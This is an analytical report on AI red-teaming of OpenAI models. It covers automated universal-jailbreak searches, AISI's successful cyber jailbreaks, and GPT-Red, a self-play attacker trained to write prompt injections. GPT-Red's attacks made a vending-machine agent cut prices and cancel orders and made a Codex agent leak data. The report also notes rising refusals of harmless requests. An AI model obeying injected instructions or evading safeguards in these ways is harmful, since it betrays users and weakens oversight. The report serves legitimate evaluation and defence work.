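Some jailbreaks make a model's answers useless, but the first two rows show that this one barely affected the model's skill. The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% therefore shows how much the safeguards blocked.

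A jailbreak can get past the safeguards at almost every step and still complete only 10% of tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the safeguards have a 98% chance of missing the jailbreak at each step, and a single block ends the attempt. The attacker would avoid a block in 0.98^100, or about 13%, of tasks. If the model can solve 83% of those, the attacker completes about 11% of all tasks, close to the figure OpenAI reported. The completion rate would fall below 1% if the chance of a miss at each step were 95%, and rise to about 50% if it were 99.5%.

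These numbers are invented, but they show how a small repair could cut the success rate to almost nothing and a slightly better jailbreak could restore it. They also support OpenAI's argument that long tasks are harder to complete, provided that a block ends the attempt. An attacker who could resume after each block would face a much smaller obstacle.

The 0% after repairs applies only to this one jailbreak, and in its account of the search OpenAI does not say how many tasks that figure covers. It also does not say how many other jailbreaks the search found, how well the second-best worked, or whether OpenAI searched again from scratch after the repairs. It gives no comparable result for biological weapons. The hours measure effort rather than how many different kinds of attack the search tried.

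The search was also separate from OpenAI's tests for prompt injection, to which it added results from GPT-Red, a trained attacker, in August.

### People kept finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They used human experts and automated methods to look for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI gave them live feedback from its classifiers and access to the safety monitor's reasoning. It reports that it addressed all their findings before launch.

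OpenAI called this its most intensive safeguard testing for any release. That is plausible given the computing effort, but OpenAI gives no headcount or hours for the four organisations, so readers can't compare the human testing with the 5,000 hours for GPT-5.

AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response to its findings. In every round before launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often developing them within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

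OpenAI's figures also suggest that the cyber safeguards were weaker than the biological ones. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones, though the two sets of examples may differ in difficulty.

### Comparing the search with the experts

AISI's six hours of expert work and OpenAI's 700,000 hours of chip time are not directly comparable, because the first figure is for GPT-5.5 and the second is for GPT-5.6. An hour of expert work is also not equivalent to an hour on a chip. The six hours exclude the experts' years of training and what they had learned from earlier OpenAI models. The experts may also have used automated tools.

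A fairer comparison uses only GPT-5.6. With OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, the model completed 10% of the CyberGym tasks before repairs. AISI's jailbreaks may have been considerably stronger, since some supported long hacking tasks, but the card gives no completion rate for them. The finding that they preserved the model's skill doesn't show that they were stronger, because OpenAI's jailbreak preserved it almost perfectly and the model still completed few tasks with the safeguards on.

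Access could explain much of AISI's success. Its testers knew the policy's exact wording, could read the monitor's reasoning and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has to guess why an attempt failed and may lose the account in the process. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI had let AISI switch off selected protections to study the others separately. OpenAI's automated search could have used the same kinds of information, but the card doesn't specify whether it did.

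The card does not give enough dates to tell whether AISI attacked the model before or after OpenAI used the search results to repair it. If AISI attacked the repaired version, its testers faced a harder target and would naturally find what the search had missed. If some of its rounds came before the repairs, part of its success may reflect weaknesses that the search also found.

The results therefore can't show whether people or machines find jailbreaks more efficiently. They do show that 700,000 GPU-hours of searching did not lead OpenAI to find and fix every serious weakness before skilled people could exploit one. AISI's success in successive rounds also suggests that OpenAI's fixes stopped particular jailbreaks more reliably than they prevented new ones. Even a very large search that finds nothing can't rule out weaknesses, because it may have looked in the wrong places.

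Automated search still has advantages. OpenAI can run it continuously, and says it will while GPT-5.6 is in use. An automated search can also rerun every known jailbreak after each change to the safeguards, which would be tedious and expensive for experts. The experts' discoveries could give the next search better starting points.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It says it aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". AISI often developed jailbreaks within hours, which seems to fall short of that aim, though OpenAI can reasonably answer that real attackers lack AISI's inside information.

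That answer is weaker once a skilled team has discovered and published a universal jailbreak, because a novice could then copy it. OpenAI plans to reproduce and repair reported jailbreaks quickly, which addresses this risk, but only once it learns of them.

OpenAI also argues that a jailbreak is only one step towards severe harm. An attacker must still get through a long chain of tasks without triggering the monitors or losing the account. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. This is a good reason not to treat every jailbreak as a catastrophe, but it becomes less reassuring as models get better at hacking.

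OpenAI responded to the remaining risk partly by blocking more activity. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that the extra blocking also inconveniences legitimate users. It kept the same safeguards when it updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in August. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports a new jailbreak test of the models without their full safeguards but lists no new red-teaming campaign against the complete system.

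## GPT-Red and GPT-6 Astra: a model trained to attack other models

OpenAI used trained attackers for only part of its search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For prompt injection, it built a dedicated attacker called GPT-Red, which it announced on 15 July 2026. The announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares the computing power used to train the attacker to that of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which teach a raw language model to behave as a finished product should.

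GPT-Red is at level 5 on the five-level scale and had several predecessors. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that in December 2025 OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to look for attacks on its browser agent. OpenAI has also used a series of increasingly strong attackers to train every production model since GPT-5.3.

### Learning by self-play

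GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defender models train at the same time by competing with each other. Each training scenario has a threat model, which states what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a software tool. A round works roughly like this:

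1. A defender receives an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack and places it in the part of the scenario that it controls.
3. The defender works on the task. GPT-Red sees how it responds and can revise the attack.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds under the threat model. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes its original task.

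The defender's reward depends on finishing the task because a model that ignored every email would be very hard to attack but useless. OpenAI reports that the resulting robustness did not reduce its models' general abilities or make them refuse legitimate requests.

Self-play also helps with the repetition that earlier attackers showed. In OpenAI's 2024 research, the target never changed, so the researchers had to reward the attacker for variety. In self-play, the defenders learn to resist an attack that keeps working, and GPT-Red then has to find another. But this only happens within the scenarios OpenAI built. Google found that training Gemini on email attacks gave it little protection against the strongest calendar attacks, so a broad set of scenarios is important.

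By the end of its training, GPT-Red could defeat nearly every model OpenAI tested it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI uses it only internally because it would also be useful to criminals.

### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on indirect prompt injection, using its own copy of a test that Dziemian and colleagues described in 2025. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and the human red teamers succeeded in 13%.

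GPT-Red therefore succeeded in at least 71% of the scenarios where the people did not. That makes it useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, even if it needed many more attempts. But the announcement doesn't give enough information to call it a better attacker than a person.

The number of attempts matters most. Suppose each attempt by a person or GPT-Red has an independent 1.4% chance of success. Ten attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once about 13% of the time, and 130 attempts about 84% of the time. Two equally skilled attackers could produce OpenAI's result if one tried 13 times as often. These numbers are invented, but a model can easily make 130 attempts in the time a person takes to make ten.

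A fair comparison could also hold time or cost equal. In an hour, a person might make one careful attack, while GPT-Red might make hundreds of poor ones. For a developer with a fixed budget, the best measure is probably the number of different weaknesses found per dollar, including the cost of training GPT-Red.

Differences in access may also explain part of the gap, as in AISI's tests of GPT-5.6. One side may have seen which tools the target used, while the other saw only its final answers. It would also help to know how experienced the people were, what they earned for a success, and whether several worked on each scenario. If 20 people tried a scenario and one success was enough, 13% would be the success rate of the group rather than of one person.

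The choice of target also limits the result. Starting with GPT-5.3, OpenAI trained its production models against the earlier attackers, so the target, GPT-5.1, hadn't had that training. The gap between GPT-Red and people could be quite different on a newer model.

Two smaller tests show what GPT-Red can do outside its training. In one, it attacked an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's use of tools. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing at the time of the announcement. An outside attacker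 might not have had such a close simulation to practise on.

In the other test, GPT-Red tried to make a Codex coding agent leak private data in ten new scenarios. It succeeded in more of them, and generated less text, than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only prompted to attack. Both attackers are models, so the comparison suggests that GPT-Red's special training helped. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and the target ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

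### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI. That rate is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training.

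GPT-5.6 Sol had learned from this attacker, so the 0.05% rate is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one. The rate also doesn't apply to attacks hidden in other content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported higher failure rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside material.

Even among direct attacks, some probably succeeded much more often than average. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says their success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%". A rate of 5%, for example, would be 100 times the overall average.

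### Astra's scores on fixed jailbreaks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated as having "Critical" cyber capability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

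The system card supports this claim partly with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that GPT-Red and other attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers and other safeguards in its products, so the table shows how often each model itself refused to give unsafe help. The figures for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, come from an appendix added on 22 September.

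| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

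The increase from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the difference between the two models because of how OpenAI obtained the prompts. Two models could each resist 90% of all jailbreaks but fail on unrelated ones. If a tester ran both on only the jailbreaks that defeat the first model, the first would score 0% and the second 90%, even though they are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models' low scores are expected for this reason and don't represent performance in ordinary use.

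GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on biology prompts from other sources. On the severe prompts in a separate OpenAI test, which draws on synthetic data, red teaming and real use, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%. That gap is 5.5 percentage points instead of about 88. In a similar test of cyber requests from real chats, Astra's average safety score was slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, at 0.970 compared with 0.983 on a scale from 0 to 1.

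OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the card, reports the cyber scores of 91.5% and 59% without explaining where the prompts came from. A reader of that post alone could easily conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about two in five cyber jailbreaks of any kind.

### What a held-out attacker adds

Astra could also have scored well because it had trained on attacks like those in the test. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, which had supplied none of Astra's training data.

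OpenAI does not give separate scores for the two halves, but the overall scores set a minimum for the held-out half. If Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, it would need 94.6% on the held-out half to score 97.3% overall for high-risk biology, and 83% on the held-out half for cyber. Any failures on the familiar half would make the held-out score higher. Astra's robustness therefore extends to at least one attacker it had not trained against, which is much better evidence than the 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

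However, the held-out attackers may resemble the ones used in training. OpenAI built both kinds, and they may share a base model, similar instructions or the same known techniques. If two attackers often produce the same trick, training against one prepares the target for the other. An outside team with its own methods would be a harder test. The prompts are also fixed, and Google found with Gemini that replayed attacks can make a model look much more robust than adaptive ones do.

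Some of the improvement may also come from refusing more often in general, a possibility OpenAI acknowledges for GPT-6 Luna. In the biology test, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra. That increase is small relative to the added safety, though it will mostly affect researchers who ask about biology every day.

### The multi-turn test

OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that read its answers and changed their approach over several turns (level 4). These attackers came from OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises, and OpenAI describes them as held out and "quite different" from the ones it used in training. A grader judged whether each answer could meaningfully help someone cause harm.

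The score depends on the attacker's budget, which is the number of attempts it may make. With a budget of *n*, the model succeeds on a request only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts. A percentage for this test therefore can't be interpreted without the budget.

OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models and calls this "promising evidence" that its robustness carries over to new attackers. This test is more convincing than the fixed prompts because the attacks can adapt to Astra and OpenAI counts the worst result over repeated attempts. However, the attackers were OpenAI's own, and they tested the model without its safeguards.

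### Two measures of prompt injection

The card has two results for indirect prompt injection, one from OpenAI and one from Gray Swan, the outside company whose benchmarks Anthropic also uses. On OpenAI's test, in which GPT-Red writes the attacks, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had safeguards switched on for this test.

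It is tempting to convert one result into the other. If Astra fails 0.21% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts is

1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 3.1%.

Gray Swan's rate is almost three times as high. Real attempts aren't independent, but that can't explain the difference, because the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is 15 × 0.21%, or 3.15%. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have succeeded at least 0.57% of the time on average.

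The two tests must therefore differ in some other way. People may have found many of Gray Swan's attacks, and Gray Swan chose which to include, whereas OpenAI's test uses the type of attacker that Astra trained against. The units may also differ, because OpenAI averages over queries to the model and a single attack on an agent can involve several queries.

If the 96.23% belongs to GPT-5.6 Sol, as seems likely, the same formula predicts that an attacker would succeed against that older model in about 44% of scenarios within 15 attempts. Gray Swan's figure is 27.0%. The formula therefore overestimates attackers' success against GPT-5.6 Sol but underestimates it against Astra, so no fixed adjustment can convert one test's results into the other's.

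On OpenAI's test, Astra reduced the failure rate per query by a factor of 18. Converting Gray Swan's rates to single attempts, again assuming that attempts are independent, gives about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a reduction by a factor of about 3.5. Both tests support OpenAI's claim that Astra is harder to attack, but the improvement is much larger on the test that uses OpenAI's own attacker. A company deciding whether to let Astra read its email should probably give more weight to Gray Swan's result.

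Anthropic's models may be even more resistant. Claude Opus 5 reportedly had an attack success rate of 2.0% over 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection. But the two companies may have used different versions of the benchmark or different safeguards, so this comparison is tentative.

### GPT-Red and people test the same product

On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about dots to the card. Dots are agents that run continuously on Astra. Each has its own computer and browser and can handle recurring work across email, text messages and Slack. Dots read a lot of material from strangers, often with nobody watching.

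An internal version of GPT-Red attacked dots by email in two ways. It had information about the tools the agent could use and the policy for when the agent must ask the user for confirmation.

- In the bulk test, each run delivered 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks. OpenAI completed 100 runs, with 16,600 attack emails in total.
- In the iterative test, GPT-Red kept revising one email after seeing how the agent had responded. OpenAI ran 100 such series, with 2,638 valid attempts in total.

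GPT-Red never succeeded in either test, but zero successes in 100 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per run. This estimate counts runs rather than attempts because attempts within a run are related and can't be treated as thousands of independent trials.

Human testers from inside and outside OpenAI posed as co-workers, online shops and automated services in email, calendar, shopping and business tasks. The agents resisted hidden instructions and attacks in attachments, and generally did not send data to outside addresses. But the testers found problems with how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It acknowledges that some known weaknesses remain, and says that exploiting them usually takes a lot of preparation and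 either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several services.

This is the opposite of the result on GPT-5.1, where GPT-Red succeeded far more often than people, most likely because Astra had been trained to resist GPT-Red's style of attack. The human testers could also choose from a wider range of situations, while GPT-Red only sent emails, and the humans may have tested an earlier version of the confirmation policies. Even so, a company that relied on GPT-Red alone would have missed these problems.

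### The search for universal jailbreaks in Astra

The jailbreak tests described so far targeted the model without its safeguards. OpenAI also used three methods to attack Astra with its safeguards in place, looking mainly for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology.

First, OpenAI reran known jailbreaks and found no material decline. The cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported produced no qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Second, OpenAI tried systematic variations of established attacks, which also produced no successful exploits. Third, it ran automated searches for new methods and found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them.

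The third result is the most important because it shows that Astra's safeguards still had unknown weaknesses after the earlier training and repairs. OpenAI does not report how many new jailbreaks there were or how much of a task they let an attacker finish. For GPT-5.6, it had published a completion rate for its best automated jailbreak before and after repairs.

OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of this work used 200,000 A100e GPU-hours. The search for GPT-5.6 used over 700,000, but this does not mean that OpenAI made less effort:

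- The 200,000 hours cover only one part of the red teaming.
- They count only the computing that Astra did while under attack, and exclude the models that wrote the attacks or helped in other ways. If those models used two and a half times as much computing as Astra, this one portion would already total 700,000 hours.
- OpenAI says that newer attackers such as GPT-Red find more for the same amount of computing.

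Unlike outsiders, the attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, so they could see why an attack had failed. This makes the search more demanding than one by an ordinary user with the same computing power, but the hours don't reflect that advantage.

### Four private firms

Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks in Astra, using human experts and automated methods. The organisations had worked with OpenAI on earlier models and knew its policies and safeguards. During the tests, they could see which layer of protection blocked each attempt.

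A jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria only if it unlocked behaviour that the policies are meant to block and left Astra capable enough to do the work. Testers first screened cyber jailbreaks on a small part of ExploitBench, then used the full benchmark. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

This is a good result for OpenAI, but the testers may still have found jailbreaks that didn't meet the criteria. For example, a jailbreak that produced some prohibited text but made Astra much worse at hacking could fail the second check. OpenAI does not report how many people took part or how long they worked. Its own searches found new jailbreaks that helped with exploits, which suggests that the firms missed them, OpenAI had already fixed them, or they fell short of the criteria.

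The UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. It also tested Astra's alignment, but the card's section on jailbreak red teaming describes no comparable attempt by AISI to break Astra's safeguards. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether Astra's better result comes from stronger protections or different testers.

For biology, the card includes a test by SecureBio, an outside group. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI and SecureBio may disagree about what Astra should refuse, so the results reflect OpenAI's refusal policy as well as the model's robustness.

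An attacker may also be able to get help without a jailbreak, by taking over a verified security professional's account. OpenAI gives these professionals looser restrictions through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With this access, Astra completed 92% of requests to create a sample exploit, compared with 2.4% under the default restrictions. OpenAI includes stolen accounts among the threats it plans for, and requires individual members of the programme to use stronger account security.

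### OpenAI's cards after September

OpenAI published an update card for two of its cheaper models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. The card keeps the sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection, but its contents list has a separate heading only for the multi-turn test, not the fixed one. OpenAI may have dropped the fixed test or moved it into the general section on jailbreaks. Dropping it would be reasonable, since a fixed test becomes less useful once models score close to 100%.

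OpenAI then announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to its *Safety* page, and describes it as an agent for cybersecurity. A model for security work will probably have to accept some requests that Astra refuses, so its refusal rates would be a poor guide to whether it is more robust than Astra.

The clearest change came with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and notes that the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

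In July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-Red succeeded less often against each new model. That finding concerned prompt injection, so the later decline in jailbreak resistance doesn't contradict it. But the decline shows that a developer can't assume a new model will be as robust as the previous one, even with strong automated attackers to train against. Changing the refusal boundary makes the model refuse more high-risk requests, including some legitimate ones, but doesn't necessarily make it harder to fool. A jailbreak that gets past the new boundary may work as well as before.

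## Which risk categories automated testing covered

OpenAI's trained attacker models mainly target prompt injection, biology, violence and cyberattacks. A model can also insult an ethnic group, encourage an eating disorder or help someone track a former partner, and developers test for most of these failures with simpler methods. The table below compares the categories on the five-level scale, which runs from attacks written by people (level 1) to attacks by a model trained for the task (level 5).

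### How the table assigns levels

The OpenAI column is based on the GPT-6 Astra card and the Anthropic column on the Claude Opus 5 card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced stronger models in November, so the levels may have risen since. Google and Meta describe their testing across several documents, so the Google column combines the Gemini 2.5 report with the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, and the Meta column combines the Llama 3 paper with the Muse Spark reports. These two columns show what each developer has documented at some point since 2024 and may overstate the coverage for its newest model.

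The coding follows six rules:

- Each cell gives the highest level documented for the category, including tests by outsiders that the developer reports.
- A test of a developer's general content rules counts for every kind of content they cover. For biological, chemical and cyber misuse, only tests aimed at those risks count.
- If a description fits two levels, the cell gives the lower one.
- An injection test counts only under prompt injection, even if the attacker's goal is to steal private data.
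- Capability tests and trials with human participants don't count.
- "Not stated" means that neither the card's summary nor its section headings name a safety test of the category. There may still be one inside a broader section. A dash marks an uncoded cell and is not evidence that testing was absent.

The last column gives the earliest card we found that describes an adaptive or trained attacker for the category. Developers may have used such attackers earlier.

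| Risk category | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Earliest adaptive or trained attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
| Cyber misuse | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
| Violence and extremism | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Gemini 2.5, July 2025 |
| Hate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None found |
| Sexual content and child safety | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None found |
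| Self-harm and mental health | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Gemini 2.5, July 2025 |
| Bias | Not stated | 2 | 4 | – | Gemini 2.5, July 2025 |
| Privacy | 2 | 2 | – | – | None found |
| Persuasion | Not stated | 2 | – | – | None found |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Gemini 2.5, July 2025 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 4 | 4 | – | 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |
| Images and speech | 2 | Not stated | 2 | – | None found |
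| Languages other than English | Not stated | Not stated | 2 | 2 | None found |

Testing is most automated for indirect prompt injection, where three of the four developers are at level 4 or above. For six of the thirteen categories, no card in this group clearly describes using an adaptive or trained attacker to test for the risk.

Some of the dates in the last column are probably too late. Meta used an adaptive model to attack Llama 3 in 2024 but didn't name the risks the attacks covered, so that work can't be placed in any row. Microsoft's million conversations with GPT-5 in August 2025 covered weapons, malware and child safety. OpenAI does not make clear whether Microsoft's software adapted its attacks to GPT-5's answers. If it did, the dates in three rows would be earlier.

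A higher number also doesn't mean a better test. Anthropic scores 2 for biology because of its graded conversations about biological weapons, but its expert red teaming and bug bounty, both at level 1, are probably more informative.

### One row in full: violence and extremism

OpenAI describes several tests of violent content in the Astra card:

- A set of difficult conversations from real use covers categories that include extremism. The conversations don't change in response to Astra, so this is level 2.
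- A second set contains conversations in which no single message reveals a plan for violence, and Astra has to notice the signs across several messages. This is also level 2.
- Tests of Astra as an agent include requests to help plan a violent attack. OpenAI grades Astra's actions as well as its final answer, but again starts from set conversations, so this is level 2.
- GPT-Red and other attacker models wrote the jailbreak prompts about violence. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red, which might suggest level 5. But the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models and could not revise them after seeing Astra's answers, so the test is at level 3.

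OpenAI also attacked Astra over several turns with adaptive attackers, but it doesn't say whether any of their requests concerned violence. If some did, the cell should be 4. Three weeks later, OpenAI reused the jailbreak prompts on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as a fixed set, so that test was at level 2.

Anthropic gets a 2 because its harmful-request tests cover its usage policy, which prohibits violent content. Its multi-turn test conversations would be level 4 if a model writes each user message in response to Claude, but the user messages may follow a script.

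Google gets a 4 because its attacker models searched for "dangerous content", which includes instructions for causing real-world harm. The Gemini 2.5 report doesn't give a separate figure for violence or extremism, so the evidence for this score is weaker than it may appear. Meta gets a 2 because it used large fixed sets of prompts, some of them adversarial, to test whether Llama 3 broke its content rules.

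### Difficult conversations from real use

OpenAI tests Astra on hate, extremism and sexual content with Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations representative of difficult cases in real use. It introduced them because recent models did so well on its older standard tests that the scores no longer showed much progress. A grader checks whether the model's answer and actions are allowed. OpenAI runs the tests without the safeguards in its products.

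OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Choosing cases this way can also make a new model look better than it is, as with tests built from old jailbreaks, because some of the older models' failures happened by chance.

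A conversation from real use resembles something a person has actually asked, which is an advantage over an attack written by a model. A user who wants a hateful joke may use slang or an allusion to local politics that an attacker model would not try. But the conversation can't continue, so if Astra refuses, testers can't learn whether the user's next message would have changed its answer.

Anthropic tests how its models handle ordinary harmful requests using single requests and longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results on Anthropic's standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5. Google uses fixed prompts to test whether Gemini follows its content rules. Its published result from testing with an attacker covers dangerous content but not hate or sexual material.

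### Simulated users in distress

OpenAI uses a more automated method for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (a user's unhealthy dependence on the model). These risks often develop slowly, in ways that a test of one answer would miss. For example, a user may begin by complaining about a bad week and mention a wish to die only after twenty messages, by which time the model may be agreeing with everything the user says.

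The simulated-user test works roughly as follows:

1. A simulator plays a user in a difficult situation and sends the first message.
2. The target model answers.
3. The simulator reads the answer and writes the user's next message, so different answers lead to different conversations.
4. A grader checks every message from the target against OpenAI's policies.

This is level 4 because the user's messages depend on the target's answers. Earlier tests used a fixed dialogue and graded only the final response. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI calls the simulated users "realistic, yet adversarial", and those two aims can conflict. An adversarial simulator may press harder than a distressed person would, and it wouldn't produce the confused fragments that a real person may write.

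The score is the share of the target's messages that are safe, which is hard to translate into the share of people who receive an unsafe one. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 93.7% on self-harm. If each conversation contained ten messages from the model, an average of 0.63 per conversation would be unsafe. Those unsafe messages could all be in 6.3% of conversations, or spread out so that 63% of conversations contained one. Also reporting the share of conversations that contain an unsafe message would solve this problem.

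OpenAI also tests self-harm with fixed conversations in which the danger becomes clear only from context. It runs some of these with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. For example, a user might ask about medicine doses on Monday and say goodbye to friends on Thursday, and neither conversation would be alarming alone. The simulated-user test, as OpenAI describes it, covers one extended conversation at a time.

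In October, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna listed a separate test, MentalHealthBench, beside the simulated-user tests. A second test is sensible because a developer could otherwise train its models to handle one simulator's style without making them better at helping people.

The Opus 5 card has separate sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 on mental health. Google's clearest evidence of testing in this area is again its search for dangerous content, which includes the promotion of suicide. That is narrower than mental health, since a model could refuse every request to encourage suicide and still respond poorly to a lonely person who talks to it for hours every day.

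### Children and teenagers

"Child safety" covers two different problems: people using a model to produce sexual material about children or to plan abuse, and young people receiving unsuitable responses from it.

OpenAI has six tests for users under 18, covering sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, and age-restricted goods or dangerous challenges. The examples come from difficult real use, and some are adversarial. OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for teenagers switched on and found improvements in all six, with the largest in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and challenges. The results are therefore closer to what a teenager would encounter than those of the jailbreak tests, provided that OpenAI has identified the user as a teenager, since the adult rules apply otherwise.

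The Opus 5 card has about two pages on child safety, and Anthropic found Opus 5.5 comparable to Opus 5. Google and Meta both describe testing by specialists, so human testers play a large part in this category even though the table shows level 2 throughout.

### Bias, privacy and persuasion

Anthropic tests Claude for political bias and, using the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, for reliance on stereotypes about social groups. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts. The Astra card has no section on bias. Google's attackers cover neutrality, which is only part of bias, and the company doesn't publish a failure rate for it.

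A model can also fail on privacy by helping a user spy on someone or by leaking information by accident. Anthropic tests for the first failure in conversations about tracking and surveillance, where Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5. OpenAI tests for accidental leaks in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each can be completed safely.

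In these tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sent data where it shouldn't in 14.1% of cases and Astra in 4.3%. OpenAI then gave both models written rules about when to ask the user for confirmation, as it does by default in its products. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 8.8%, while Astra's was essentially unchanged at 4.5%. The rules seem to help more with a model that leaks data more often. They may also fail to prevent leaks when the model doesn't detect that it is disclosing anything.

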